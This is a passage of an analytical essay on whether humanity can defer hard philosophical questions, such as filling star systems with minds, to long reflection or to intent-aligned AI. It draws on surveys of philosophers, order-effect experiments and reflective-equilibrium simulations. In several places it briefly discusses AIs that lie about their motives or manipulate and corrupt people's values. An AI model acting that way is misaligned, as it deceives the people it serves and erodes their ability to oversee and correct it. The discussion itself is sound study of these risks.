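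Part of his case is that people can survive most philosophical mistakes. They probably make them all the time, on questions from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. These mistakes can do harm, but they ruin the future only if they put people permanently on the wrong path. He adds that unclear cases often matter less. If you value life, and it is unclear whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, then whatever makes it unclear may also give you less reason to care about the pattern. This argument is stronger for the pattern than for simulated minds, because a mind could be very unlike ours and still be in pain.

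Carlsmith recommends that builders first make AIs that don't go rogue. He thinks this needs little philosophy, because people don't need a sophisticated theory to know that they don't want AIs to kill everyone or lie about their motives. Those AIs would then help with the questions that need more, and decisions such as how to colonise space could wait until then. Manipulation is an exception that worries him, because even the AIs that help with this work will be in a position to manipulate people. He also thinks that wrong answers about space colonisation or world government could be catastrophic if they became locked in, and that AIs with the wrong approach to decision theory could cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

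This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that the builders of the first powerful AIs must have a finished theory of philosophy, but Dai's argument doesn't require one. His own list includes a long reflection and corrigible AIs, both of which leave the answers for later. The two men disagree about whether people can know that the next few steps are good ones. In January 2026, Dai replied by asking what would happen if AIs surpassed humans in most areas but lagged in philosophy or did it in a distorted way. He thought it would then be too late to pause. If he is right, building such AIs is itself one of the permanent steps. He later noticed a "narrow path" out, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to stop. He expects AIs to lack this kind of judgement by default, though he thinks it may be easier to instil than philosophical competence.

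Carlsmith's advice is easy to follow in the case of the star systems, since people can hold off launching the probes. It is harder to apply to a decision that nobody recognises as permanent when they make it.

### How complete is the list?

A reader called Shmi objected to listing the routes at all. Shmi suspects an "argument from lack of imagination" whenever someone claims, outside a mathematical proof, that there are only so many ways to do something. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others could come up with. If people have worked on a problem for some time and found every plausible approach hard, he asked, isn't that still evidence that the problem is really difficult?

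Shmi agreed that it was, especially when the people involved had solved similar problems before. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists who had succeeded with other forces tried to bring gravity into quantum theory, and hardly anyone expected so little progress half a century later. But Shmi also gave an example on the other side. Physicists found a seemingly unavoidable flaw, the Landau pole, in theories like the quantum theory of electromagnetism, and Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of it. Others worked around the flaw, and the theory became the most precise in physics, although Shmi says it is still mathematically inconsistent. Shmi suspects that people could likewise align AI adequately without resolving every philosophical difficulty.

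The history of Dai's list supports Shmi to some extent. It grew from three routes to five in six years. Another reader proposed a sixth, in which progress in AI makes hard philosophical problems much easier. This reader's examples included the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played a game of trust against one another, showing how cooperation can benefit the players. Dai had mentioned in 2013 that any superintelligence might naturally take up philosophy, though he saw no way to be confident of this beforehand. He also wanted to make people smarter before anyone built such machines, an idea that doesn't appear on the 2019 list. In a later comment on MacAskill's idea of a viatopia, Dai wrote that the problems seem to need some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy, and that he would love to hear other ideas for getting around them.

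So the list doesn't show that a good future is impossible without solved philosophy, and Dai doesn't claim that it does. William_S was about right to accept the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because "we risk losing large amounts of value", but not as a reason to think that a pretty good future requires great philosophical progress. Dai's reply makes this modest version somewhat more alarming. He returned to the danger that AIs will corrupt people's values, and said that he saw few ways to deal with it besides a lot more philosophical progress. People whose values had been corrupted might not even want the common-sense utopia.

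## How well humans do philosophy

Dai's argument assumes that people can't answer the important philosophical questions today, and he thinks this is partly because humans are bad at philosophy. Ord, replying to him under *The Long (Self-)Correction* in 2026, was very sympathetic but wasn't sure "how to make 'humans are bad at philosophy' into a meaningful statement". His doubt is understandable, because we judge a chess player bad by comparison with better players, and we know of no species that does philosophy better than humans.

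The claim that humans are bad at philosophy can mean at least three things that people can check. Humans may be slow, and need centuries to settle a question. They may be unreliable, so that their answers depend on things irrelevant to the question. Or they may be badly calibrated, and surer of their answers than their record justifies. Which of these is true matters a lot for deferral. Extra time is what a slow reasoner needs, but an unreliable one may use it to make new mistakes, and a badly calibrated one may stop reflecting and act too early.

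### How far philosophers agree

One way to judge speed is to see how much philosophers have come to agree. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 professional philosophers, most in English-speaking countries, to give their views in the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned toward each answer. It leaves out those who chose something else, and respondents could endorse more than one view.

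| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Are some moral claims true whatever anyone's attitudes are? | Yes (moral realism) 62%, no 26% |
| What is the best general theory of ethics? | One about character (virtue ethics) 37%, about duties (deontology) 32%, about results (consequentialism) 31% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Would you survive if a digital copy replaced your brain? | Yes 28%, no 54% |
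| Can some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice? | Take both boxes 39%, take one 31% |

These are close to the questions that Dai says a good future depends on. The case against justified true belief is a standard example of something philosophers have settled, but 24% of those who answered the question still accepted that theory of knowledge or leaned toward it. Among philosophers who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points.

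Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), used the 2009 results to argue that philosophy makes progress, but much less than mathematics and the natural sciences. He measures a field's progress by how far its members have converged on true answers to the questions it considered big at the start of some period. Starting from past questions is fairer to philosophy, since disagreement is part of what makes today's questions big. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it.

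One could give philosophy some credit for physics and the other fields that grew out of it. Chalmers suggests measuring progress from 1809 or 1909, when physics was already a separate field. Psychology, logic and linguistics have separated from philosophy since then, but he thinks the questions they resolved are only a small fraction of philosophy's big ones. Psychology, for instance, has done little to settle how the mind relates to the body.

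His explanation is that philosophical arguments almost always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. For example, a totalist might argue that it can't be bad to create a mind that will be glad to exist. A critical-level theorist can deny this, admit that the denial sounds odd, and refine the theory to make it sound less odd. Both sides then understand the dispute better, but they still disagree.

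The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suspects that humans aren't clever enough to do philosophy well. He argues that progress has been too poor for us to be far above the level of intelligence required, and that it would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at it. Chalmers replies that this coincidence seems to have happened in mathematics and science, where humans are only just clever enough to succeed. He thinks the question is open.

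A more flattering explanation, which OUPblog attributes to the philosopher David Papineau, is that philosophers do make progress, but slowly, because the issues are so hard. Slow progress alone can't show whether the reasoners are weak or the questions are hard, and with no better philosophers for comparison, it is unclear how much the distinction means. Dai's argument works either way, because people who have to decide about the star systems this century would still lack an answer.

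### Judgements that change with the order of the questions

A slow process could still be trustworthy if the judgements that go into it were sound. Researchers can test whether a judgement is reliable by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which dilemma came first. The order affected all three groups about equally.

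They then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Respondents rated each act on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

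When the sidetrack case came first, 24% of respondents rated the two acts the same, compared with 45% when the pushing case came first. The order was random, so at least a fifth of these people would have given a different answer about whether the acts were equivalent if they had read the cases in the other order. Order affected philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the figure rose from 26% to 56%, including a variant in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. That group had only 99 people, too few to conclude that order affects specialists more than other philosophers.

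Wording had an even larger effect. Suppose two programmes could fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, so both save 200 people on average. When the first dilemma of this kind described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when it described how many would die, so the wording alone decided the answer for nearly half of them.

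Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but the effects didn't shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these issues.

In 2012 the order of the cases also influenced whether philosophers accepted a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. This result did not replicate in the later experiment, where the order made no detectable difference to philosophers (59% against 62%). So the evidence that verdicts on cases are unstable is much better than the evidence that whole theories are.

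In a preregistered 2021 study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five further biases. Philosophers' judgments about a disease-style case again depended on whether it was described in terms of people being saved or people dying. They did better than laypeople on one story, in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should do it when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed, while philosophers showed no significant difference. But one of the researchers acknowledged that the effect on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fifth supposed bias, in which people judge their own acts differently from other people's, probably doesn't exist in either group.

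Antti Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends ethicists' usual methods against such findings, partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. This is a reasonable point about the experiments, since even in the slower condition respondents typically spent about a minute and a half on their first dilemma, whereas an ethicist may think about such a case for years and hear dozens of objections to a verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect a famous writer on these dilemmas, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, to reverse a verdict because of the order of the cases, but they haven't found the level of expertise at which the effect goes away.

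This evidence is a reason to worry about leaving the question of the star systems to future reflection, but it does not show that doing so would be a mistake. The experiments included no case about trillions of simulated minds, but there is little reason to expect people's judgments to be steadier on a case so much less familiar than the boxcar.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers' disagreements may also undermine whatever individual philosophers think they know. Helen Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, defends a version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

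1. On most substantive philosophical questions, people who are equally able and equally well informed disagree.
2. They have no agreed way of finding out who is mistaken.
3. Someone in that position isn't entitled to claim to know the answer.
4. So philosophers know very few substantive answers.

Outside philosophy, people can often settle such disputes. If I claim that you would have missed the bus without your alarm clock, you can tell me that you were already awake, and I will change my mind. Williamson defends thought experiments as everyday reasoning of this kind, but Beebee answers that even if he is right, this helps only where philosophers already agree.

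To support the third step, Beebee imagines two sensible people looking at an animal in a zoo. One thinks it is a zebra. The other thinks it is a painted mule, because the zoo is short of money and last month's zebra looked ill and rather different. Neither can rule out the other's view, so Beebee concludes that neither knows what the animal is, even though one of them must be right. Philosophers are worse off because they may never settle their disagreements, whereas someone will eventually find out what the animal is.

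David Lewis held that when philosophers reach a deadlock, the one who is right typically knows it, though they may temporarily lose that knowledge while discussing the opponent's view. Nicholas Rescher held that people weigh things like simplicity and common sense differently, and that each can know a thesis by their own standards. Chalmers thinks he would still know that he is conscious however many able philosophers denied that consciousness exists.

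Beebee answers that even if some individual philosophers have knowledge, philosophers as a group don't. She compares them with a team of detectives. If one officer reports that the suspect lives with her mother and another that she lives with her sister, the team doesn't know where she lives, no matter how good the correct officer's evidence is. I think this point matters more for deferral, because humanity would fill the star systems as a group.

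But the argument may undermine itself, because its third step is a philosophical claim that able philosophers dispute. In the 2020 survey, 70% of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% thought that they can't. So anyone who accepts the third step seems to have to stop claiming to know it. A defender could exempt the step from its own rule, but would need a good reason. A defender could also reply that anyone who gives up the step because other philosophers reject it is following it. The objection is therefore quite a good reason not to be certain that disagreement destroys knowledge, but it doesn't show that totalists or their opponents know the truth about population ethics.

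Aaron Segal (2024), in *Systematicity and Skepticism*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on disagreement. Philosophical questions are so closely connected that a plausible answer to one usually has implausible consequences for another. A person might find it obvious that humans are purely material, then doubt it after thinking about what it takes for many particles to make up one thing. Segal argues that if the evidence would keep swinging between "probably true" and "probably false", it is irrational to settle on a belief now. He points out that people can stick to their opinions even when the evidence isn't stable, so the survey's finding that individual philosophers' views barely moved in eleven years need not count against his argument.

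Beebee proposes that instead of seeking knowledge, philosophers should work out which combinations of views survive criticism, and that each philosopher can then settle on one. This is probably achievable, but it would leave a Long Reflection with a list of defensible positions on what to do with the star systems and no way to choose among them.

### Dai's list of human flaws

Dai thinks that the trouble goes well beyond academic philosophy. In July 2026 he listed eight human flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI:

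- People have no workable moral framework, since consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems.
- They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
- They don't realise this, despite what he considers overwhelming evidence.
- In practice their morality is a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful philosophy and strategy.
- They care a great deal about power and status, which one person can gain only at another's expense, and almost never discuss this when planning how to improve the future.
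- They are easy to manipulate, and can also go off the rails by themselves, through flattery, hero worship or plausible-sounding philosophy such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism.
- They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of the other flaws.
- They underestimate how the flaws interact, and so they trust partial solutions.

He had raised the point about status earlier, in *Morality is Scary* (2021), where he warned that alignment researchers tend to picture people who know they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out of it. He wrote that this describes moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but not most people. If he is right, a more thoughtful version of an ordinary person might just be better at winning their group's approval. One reader replied that there may be good reasons for giving philosophers low status, because a society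 that gave its highest honours to reflection would get little done, and added that status is what gets many people to do anything at all. Even if both points are true, they don't make people better at judging what to do with a galaxy.

This reader also rejected the idea that people lack a workable moral framework. The reader argued that tribes that coordinated on rules like not killing their own members survived, and that people call such rules "morality". Theories like consequentialism, in this view, have exceptions because they are rough summaries of the rules. But even if this explains where morality came from, no tribe needed a rule about simulated minds, so we can't use that history to decide whether to create them.

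Dai's evidence for overconfidence includes the early years of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped found, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. He thinks people in both cases tried to have the largest possible impact while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. The critical reader replied that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than a philosophical error, and that competence varies greatly from person to person. I think the reader is right about FTX, at least in that one fraud is weak evidence about how well people in general judge their own reasoning.

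Research on philosophers provides better evidence. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger experiment, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the boxcar cases and the doctrine of double effect. The order of the cases affected them at least as much as it affected the other philosophers, so their belief that their opinions were stable was unreliable.

The survey supports the same conclusion. About 66% of respondents chose exactly one of the three general theories of ethics. Virtue ethics was the most popular choice among them, with 25% of all respondents. If at most one of the theories is correct, then at most 38% of those who picked a single theory picked the right one. Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask how confident people were, but on that assumption an average confidence above 38% in this group would be too high.

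Ord accepted most of Dai's diagnosis. He sees the flaws as problems to fix during a Long Reflection, and he is more hopeful than Dai that people can fix them.

### Has morality improved?

Ord is optimistic mainly because of the progress humanity has made over the past three thousand years, even though for much of that time very few people were free to think about these questions and they had little contact with each other. He claims that if people remove the traps that could stop this process and give it long enough, "we should get there". Dai cites the same history more warily, writing that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress". He hopes his proposed Long Self-Correction would preserve the conditions under which this happened, even though they aren't yet understood.

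One reader finds nothing mysterious about humanity's moral improvement. Being nice in public has always earned trust, and cameras and mass audiences have raised the reward. Behaving well has also become easier. A rich person in 2026 can pay for household help, while a noble in 1526 had many more uses for slaves, and people now have more time to think about right and wrong. The reader regards the improvement as mostly superficial and cites the treatment of animals as proof, since people are doing what others expect both when they say they oppose cruelty and when they pay for factory farming.

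If incentives and wealth explain the whole record of moral progress, the record is little evidence of how well people reason, and the progress could reverse when the incentives change. Chalmers gives this explanation some support by suggesting that philosophers may have come to agree that all people are equal because the rest of society did. But social approval doesn't obviously explain why 45% of philosophers in the 2020 survey thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, in societies where meat is cheap and most people eat it. Some of that is probably the result of argument. Most of what people call moral progress, however, has been change in what whole societies do, and there it is very hard to separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of growing wealth.

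People also judge the record by today's values. Any society whose values had drifted for three thousand years, in whatever direction, would see its ancestors gradually approaching its own views and call that progress. The end of legal slavery looks like much more than drift, because slaves had compelling reasons to object to slavery even when their owners didn't listen. But there is no comparable group to consult about the star systems, because the minds in question don't exist yet.

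## Whether more reflection leads to one answer

Ord's hope that humanity "should get there" if it has long enough assumes that reflection leads to one answer. Even if people fix every flaw on Dai's list, so that those who reflect on the star systems are capable, honest and in no hurry, their conclusion may still depend on which arguments and facts they meet first, who takes part, which changes to themselves they allow, and when they stop.

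People use "reflective equilibrium" in two ways, which obscures the question of whether more reflection leads to one answer. Philosophers usually mean a fit between principles and judgements that the next argument may upset. Yudkowsky and many of his readers mean the final state of someone who has considered every argument. The forum post *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* points out that nobody knows whether a given person has exactly one such final state. The person may have several, depending on the order in which they consider the arguments, or none, if their conclusions never stop changing.

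### One person reflects twice

Ruth has to choose between a trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each and ten billion minds with a welfare of 50 each, and she is undecided between totalism and a critical-level view. She judges one argument at a time and reconsiders a judgement only if she finds a mistake in it. She has two arguments to consider.

The crowd argument counts against totalism because totalism implies that a large enough crowd of barely happy minds is better than ten billion very happy ones, since the crowd has more total happiness. A trillion minds would be enough, and many people find that hard to accept.

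The torment argument counts against critical levels. If the critical level is 2, the trillion minds, with a welfare of 1 each, are worth minus a trillion. Ten billion minds in torment, with a welfare of minus 50 each, are worth ten billion times minus 52, or minus 520 billion. So on this view it would be better to create ten billion tormented minds than a trillion minds who are mildly glad to be alive. Lowering the critical level to 1 removes this result, but it returns with two trillion minds at a welfare of 0.5. For any critical level above zero, a large enough population with positive welfare below that level will produce the same result.

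Suppose Ruth hears the crowd argument first. She judges that no number of barely happy minds could be better than the ten billion, and she adopts a critical level. The torment argument then shocks her. Accepting it would mean giving up a settled judgement, so she asks whether her shock is reliable and decides it isn't, because nobody can picture a trillion lives. She keeps the critical level and chooses the ten billion.

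Now suppose she starts again, with no memory of this, and hears the torment argument first. She judges that no number of happy minds could be worse than ten billion minds in torment. That rules out every critical level above zero and leaves her with totalism. When the crowd argument then shocks her, she reminds herself that nobody can picture a trillion lives, so she stays a totalist and chooses the trillion.

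Both times Ruth considered the same arguments, followed the same rule, and gave up one intuition for the same respectable reason. Each time, she would say she had reflected well. If the two versions of her read each other's notes, each would think the other had explained away the clear case and trusted the doubtful one. Learning that the order made the difference might embarrass her, but she still wouldn't know which answer to drop.

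She could instead weigh both arguments together at the end. That is probably wiser, but she would need a way to compare the two intuitions, and different ways favour different theories. She might also abandon both theories for one on which variety has value, but she would then have to face the arguments against it.

### How often reasoners part ways

Ruth's case shows only that such a split can happen. To see how common splits might be, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten reasoners, each working alone. Each case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition, and when an intuition clashes with the principle, a reasoner can suppress the intuition (as Ruth did), postpone the case,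 choose a new model case or change the limit.

When the reasoners started from different principles, nearly all of them ended with different ones. Even those who started from the same principle often diverged, and more intuitions made divergence more likely because each clash gave them another chance to settle it differently. They came close to agreement when they shared the starting principle, the habits for settling clashes, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much, and they suspect that people who agree have influenced one another.

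These reasoners never reopen a verdict, which probably makes the order of cases matter more than it would for people who do. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) uses a model in which reasoners see all the claims at once and look for the best balance between a theory's fit with their commitments, its simplicity and scope, and loyalty to their initial views. They reached a full equilibrium in 13,621 runs. In 77% of these, they could reach only one equilibrium, and in the rest, ties between equally good revisions led to several. When two reasoners started from different commitments and each could reach only one equilibrium, they reached the same one in 27% of pairs.

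Reflection did bring Freivogel's reasoners closer together. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. In a further test with 30 artificial debates, the reasoners began from every possible position. In a typical debate, about 870 starting positions led to only about 22 endpoints. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium permits several justified outlooks, but not just any outlook.

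That is reassuring about whole outlooks, but less so about any single question. In all 30 debates, every claim appeared at some endpoint and its denial at another. If one of the claims had been "fill the star system with a trillion minds", able reasoners could have ended up either accepting or rejecting it.

Neither simulation lets the reasoners talk to each other, which might help them agree. But the outcome of discussion also depends on procedure, at least among today's AI systems. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes debates between six AI agents over three rounds. A group's final position depended on the model and, for some models and questions, on how many agents had started on each side. When agents running on GPT-6-sol argued their assigned side in an opening statement, none of them later changed sides. When the researchers hid an agent's own contributions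 before asking for its final view, 47% changed sides. In a simulated medical case in *Ask WhAI* (2025), AI agents read the same data differently depending on whether sceptical neurologists or more open-minded rheumatologists had seen the patient early on. These findings are weak evidence about a wise civilisation with thousands of years to reflect, because the agents were playing assigned roles for a short time. They are more relevant to plans in which AI systems do the reflecting.

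### Many idealised selves

An idealised subjectivist might accept all this and still say that what is good for Ruth is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith asks which reflection counts as ideal. Something like this view was his own best guess, but he had come to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

Ideal reflection cannot be defined as reflection that leaves a person's values unchanged, because its purpose is to form those values out of conflicting desires, habits and beliefs. If people stored their values in one place, it would be easy to settle whether more reflection leads to one answer. An engineer could, for example, make a paperclip machine more intelligent without changing the line of code that mentions paperclips, and be sure that its values hadn't changed.

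Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He says this is a bit like happiness, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe is wise or has become an alien.

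Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel with no false statements or bad logic turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, she is mistaken to be an altruist now. If it doesn't, the novel is just brainwashing, and a manipulative AI might learn to write others like it. After reading it, she would be sure that it had corrected her views, so her later opinion can't settle whether ideal reflection includes it.

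Carlsmith considers ways to pick out the right procedure and finds problems with each. Facts alone don't seem to be enough. Ruth already knows all the arithmetic, and if knowing some facts about the world can't tell her what to value for its own sake, it is hard to see how knowing all of them could. Someone also has to decide how much weight reflection gives to simple theories versus intuitions, and that looks like a value judgement.

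Ruth could rely on the methods she favours today, but she may be as uncertain about methods as she is about minds. Her choice might depend on the weather or on which books she happened to read. This approach would also imply that she can't be wrong about methods, even though some people prefer methods that would permanently exclude inconvenient facts.

The remaining option is to use the method she would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, because choosing among her idealised selves seems to require the values that the procedure was supposed to supply.

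Deciding when to stop reflecting raises the same problem. Suppose what is good for Ruth is what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith would ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or someone to check the checkers. Each change seems to correct possible mistakes in the previous version, so no stopping point looks ideal.

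### Who chooses the procedure?

How to reflect is itself a hard philosophical question, so people who defer such questions might want to defer this one too. If they leave it to the procedure they have in mind, they assume that procedure is good. If they leave it to another, they have to say why they trust that one, and so on. Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, faces a version of this problem, and *Why Reflective Equilibrium?* (2014) examines whether it applies to the choice of method itself.

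A procedure can easily pass its own test, or as Carlsmith puts it, "self-ratification is too cheap". For example, someone who brainwashed Ruth into maximising paperclips could also convince her that the brainwashing was a great insight.

The circle can still be harmless. Suppose people could decide about the star systems through a worldwide debate, a thousand years of thought by a few philosophers, or an AI's prediction of what a wiser humanity would want. They use each method to decide which of the three to use. If the answer is always the worldwide debate, it doesn't matter much which method they started with. If each method's answer is itself, the starting choice decides the outcome. The answers might also form a ring, with each method leading to the next, and then people who followed them would never reach a decision about the star systems.

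Agreement between reflection procedures is better evidence when the procedures are very different. Three debates with slightly different rules may all end in favour of debating because they share a flaw. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that every version of him adopts it on the way to full information. All his idealised selves would then agree, and it isn't clear that an idealising subjectivist could call the result an error.

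A regress can also settle on an answer. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, studied people who are unsure which theory of choice is right, unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on. He proved that under certain conditions this hierarchy converges on a precise value for each option, and that the result extends to moral uncertainty. For example, suppose the theories Ruth takes seriously score an option at 0 and 100, the rules she might use to combine those theories score it at 40 and 60, and the rules for combining those rules score it at 48 and 52. The scores get closer together, so each further level matters less. But the result assumes that it makes sense to say how much better one option is than another. It also concerns one person's hierarchy, and someone else's may converge on a different value.

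One of Carlsmith's readers proposed moving in small steps, with people at each step approving the next. They would first remove the risk of extinction and the most destructive conflicts, and would then be better able to decide how to keep reflecting. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable. The reader admitted that the approach stops helping once people have fixed the obvious problems, and that even the early steps can shift the balance of power between groups.

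### If the answers differ

Different answers may still overlap on what matters most. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing so really would be a mistake for him. Both of Ruth's conclusions imply that creating tormented minds is bad and that ten billion very happy minds are much better than an empty star system.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that today's agreement about the value of things like health and wealth will last. People agree on these partly because they are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may break down once technology lets everyone pursue exactly what they value. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two classical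 utilitarians, who both want to maximise happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are moral truths, people might agree on them more readily, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that most people would find these truths strange and might not act on them. So it seems fairly reasonable to expect future people to avoid what nearly everyone abhors, but much less reasonable to expect them to agree on the best use of the stars.

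They might compromise instead. The table shows what two star systems are worth to Ruth the totalist and to Ruth the critical-level theorist, in billions of units of welfare, with a critical level of 2.

| Use of the two star systems | Totalism | Critical level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trillion mildly happy minds in each | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| One of each kind | 1,500 | −520 |
| Ten billion very happy minds in each | 1,000 | 960 |
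| Both empty | 0 | 0 |

The critical-level theorist would rather leave both star systems empty than give each side one, though that split seems fair. Filling both with very happy minds gives her everything she wants and gives the totalist half of what she wants. The totalist might accept that in return for something else she values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call such bargains moral trade. They think it could work very well between people who want different things, for example by letting one group make the Milky Way a common-sense utopia while the totalists get all the other galaxies. It works less well between groups who each want every available resource for their own precise purpose. Moral trade also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about simulated minds could threaten to torment many of them unless those who do care hand over resources. The outcome depends on who holds power, when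 people bargain, and what happens if bargaining fails, so people would still have to choose a procedure. They may at least find it easier to reject bad procedures. Carlsmith points out that people who can't agree on the best voting rule can still agree to avoid one that makes everyone lose horribly.

The most practical reply is to keep options open and not act on a final answer yet. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord counts building superintelligent AI among the steps that a Long Reflection should delay. He worries less that a bad initial design could doom the reflection, partly because he wouldn't give it a formal structure, and he expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less sure, since he sees no apparent way early on to guarantee that the process won't drift towards a wrong destination or that people won't end it too soon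 out of overconfidence.

Another reader in that discussion suggested never pushing any set of values to its limit, and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The reader also wondered about using the values of 2026 to restrain later ones, but admitted that earlier civilisations might have used their own values in this way to keep wives obedient.

By Ord's estimate, both versions of Ruth lose very little by leaving the star systems empty, even for a very long time. Someone who sees no benefit in creating happy minds loses nothing. Waiting also gives people time to try different procedures and see how far the results agree. But they would still have to judge which procedures should count and when the agreement was good enough to act on.

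Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose without a higher authority to follow. He treats his idealised selves as advisers, whose view he could reject even if they all agreed. This approach suits a single person better than humanity. If people each made such a choice about the star systems, they might disagree, and they would still need a way to decide whose choice to act on.

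## Why an AI that does what people want may not be enough

People could try handing that problem to an AI too. If they had an intent-aligned AI at least as good at metaethics as they are, they could tell it to do whatever thinking they would otherwise have done themselves, including deciding which procedure to use. Nobody would need to solve metaethics before building the AI.

One forum writer used to think it very important to solve metaethics first, but mostly gave up that view after hearing this argument, and defended the argument in a 2023 response to Dai. The writer imagines a simplified machine that takes a single command, in ordinary language, from a single user. From then on, however intelligent it becomes, it tries to bring about what the user meant. The user tells it to maximise ethical goodness.

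Commanding an AI to pursue ethical goodness sounds reckless, because the user has no finished theory of what that is. But if questioned straight after giving the command, the user would say that "ethical goodness" could include things they have never thought of, that it doesn't include special treatment for their friends, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power corrupted them next year. So an AI that follows the user's intention will look for considerations the user missed, and it won't take orders from the user if they later become corrupted. Any choice that is clearly wrong would also be clearly wrong to the user, so the AI shouldn't make it. Misunderstanding also seems unlikely. The writer thought in 2023 that GPT-4, released that year, already had a good idea of what people mean by such commands, and a far more capable AI could also work on improving its own philosophy.

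The writer treats Dai's worry in the same way. Dai fears that an obedient AI might settle on bad ethics. But if asked what he meant by "bad", he would presumably include kinds of badness he hasn't thought of yet, and an AI that followed his intention would try to avoid those too. The writer argues that the only remaining worry is that the person giving the command may have different ethics from Dai's.

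This is probably the strongest case for deferral through intent alignment, and it works well against the fear that a literal-minded machine will carry out a badly worded order. It helps less with the star systems. The user doesn't know whether ethical goodness involves a critical level, and may have no answer if asked which of Ruth's two reflections they meant. They want the AI to get it right but haven't settled what that would consist of. The AI would have to do some philosophy to settle it, and questioning the user can't show whether it did the philosophy well.

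The writer concedes that things could still go wrong. A selfish, malicious or short-sighted person might give the command. So might someone with slightly different metaethics, though the writer expects this to matter little among people who are fairly democratic and unselfish. An earlier, weaker AI might also have already changed what everyone wants. In the writer's deliberately silly example, Coca-Cola runs an advertising campaign so persuasive that anyone in charge of the aligned AI would sincerely tell it to fill the universe with Coca-Cola, and the AI would obey because that is what the user means. The writer asked for more realistic stories of this kind, especially any in which progress in metaethics would help.

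### Corrupting values by accident or on purpose

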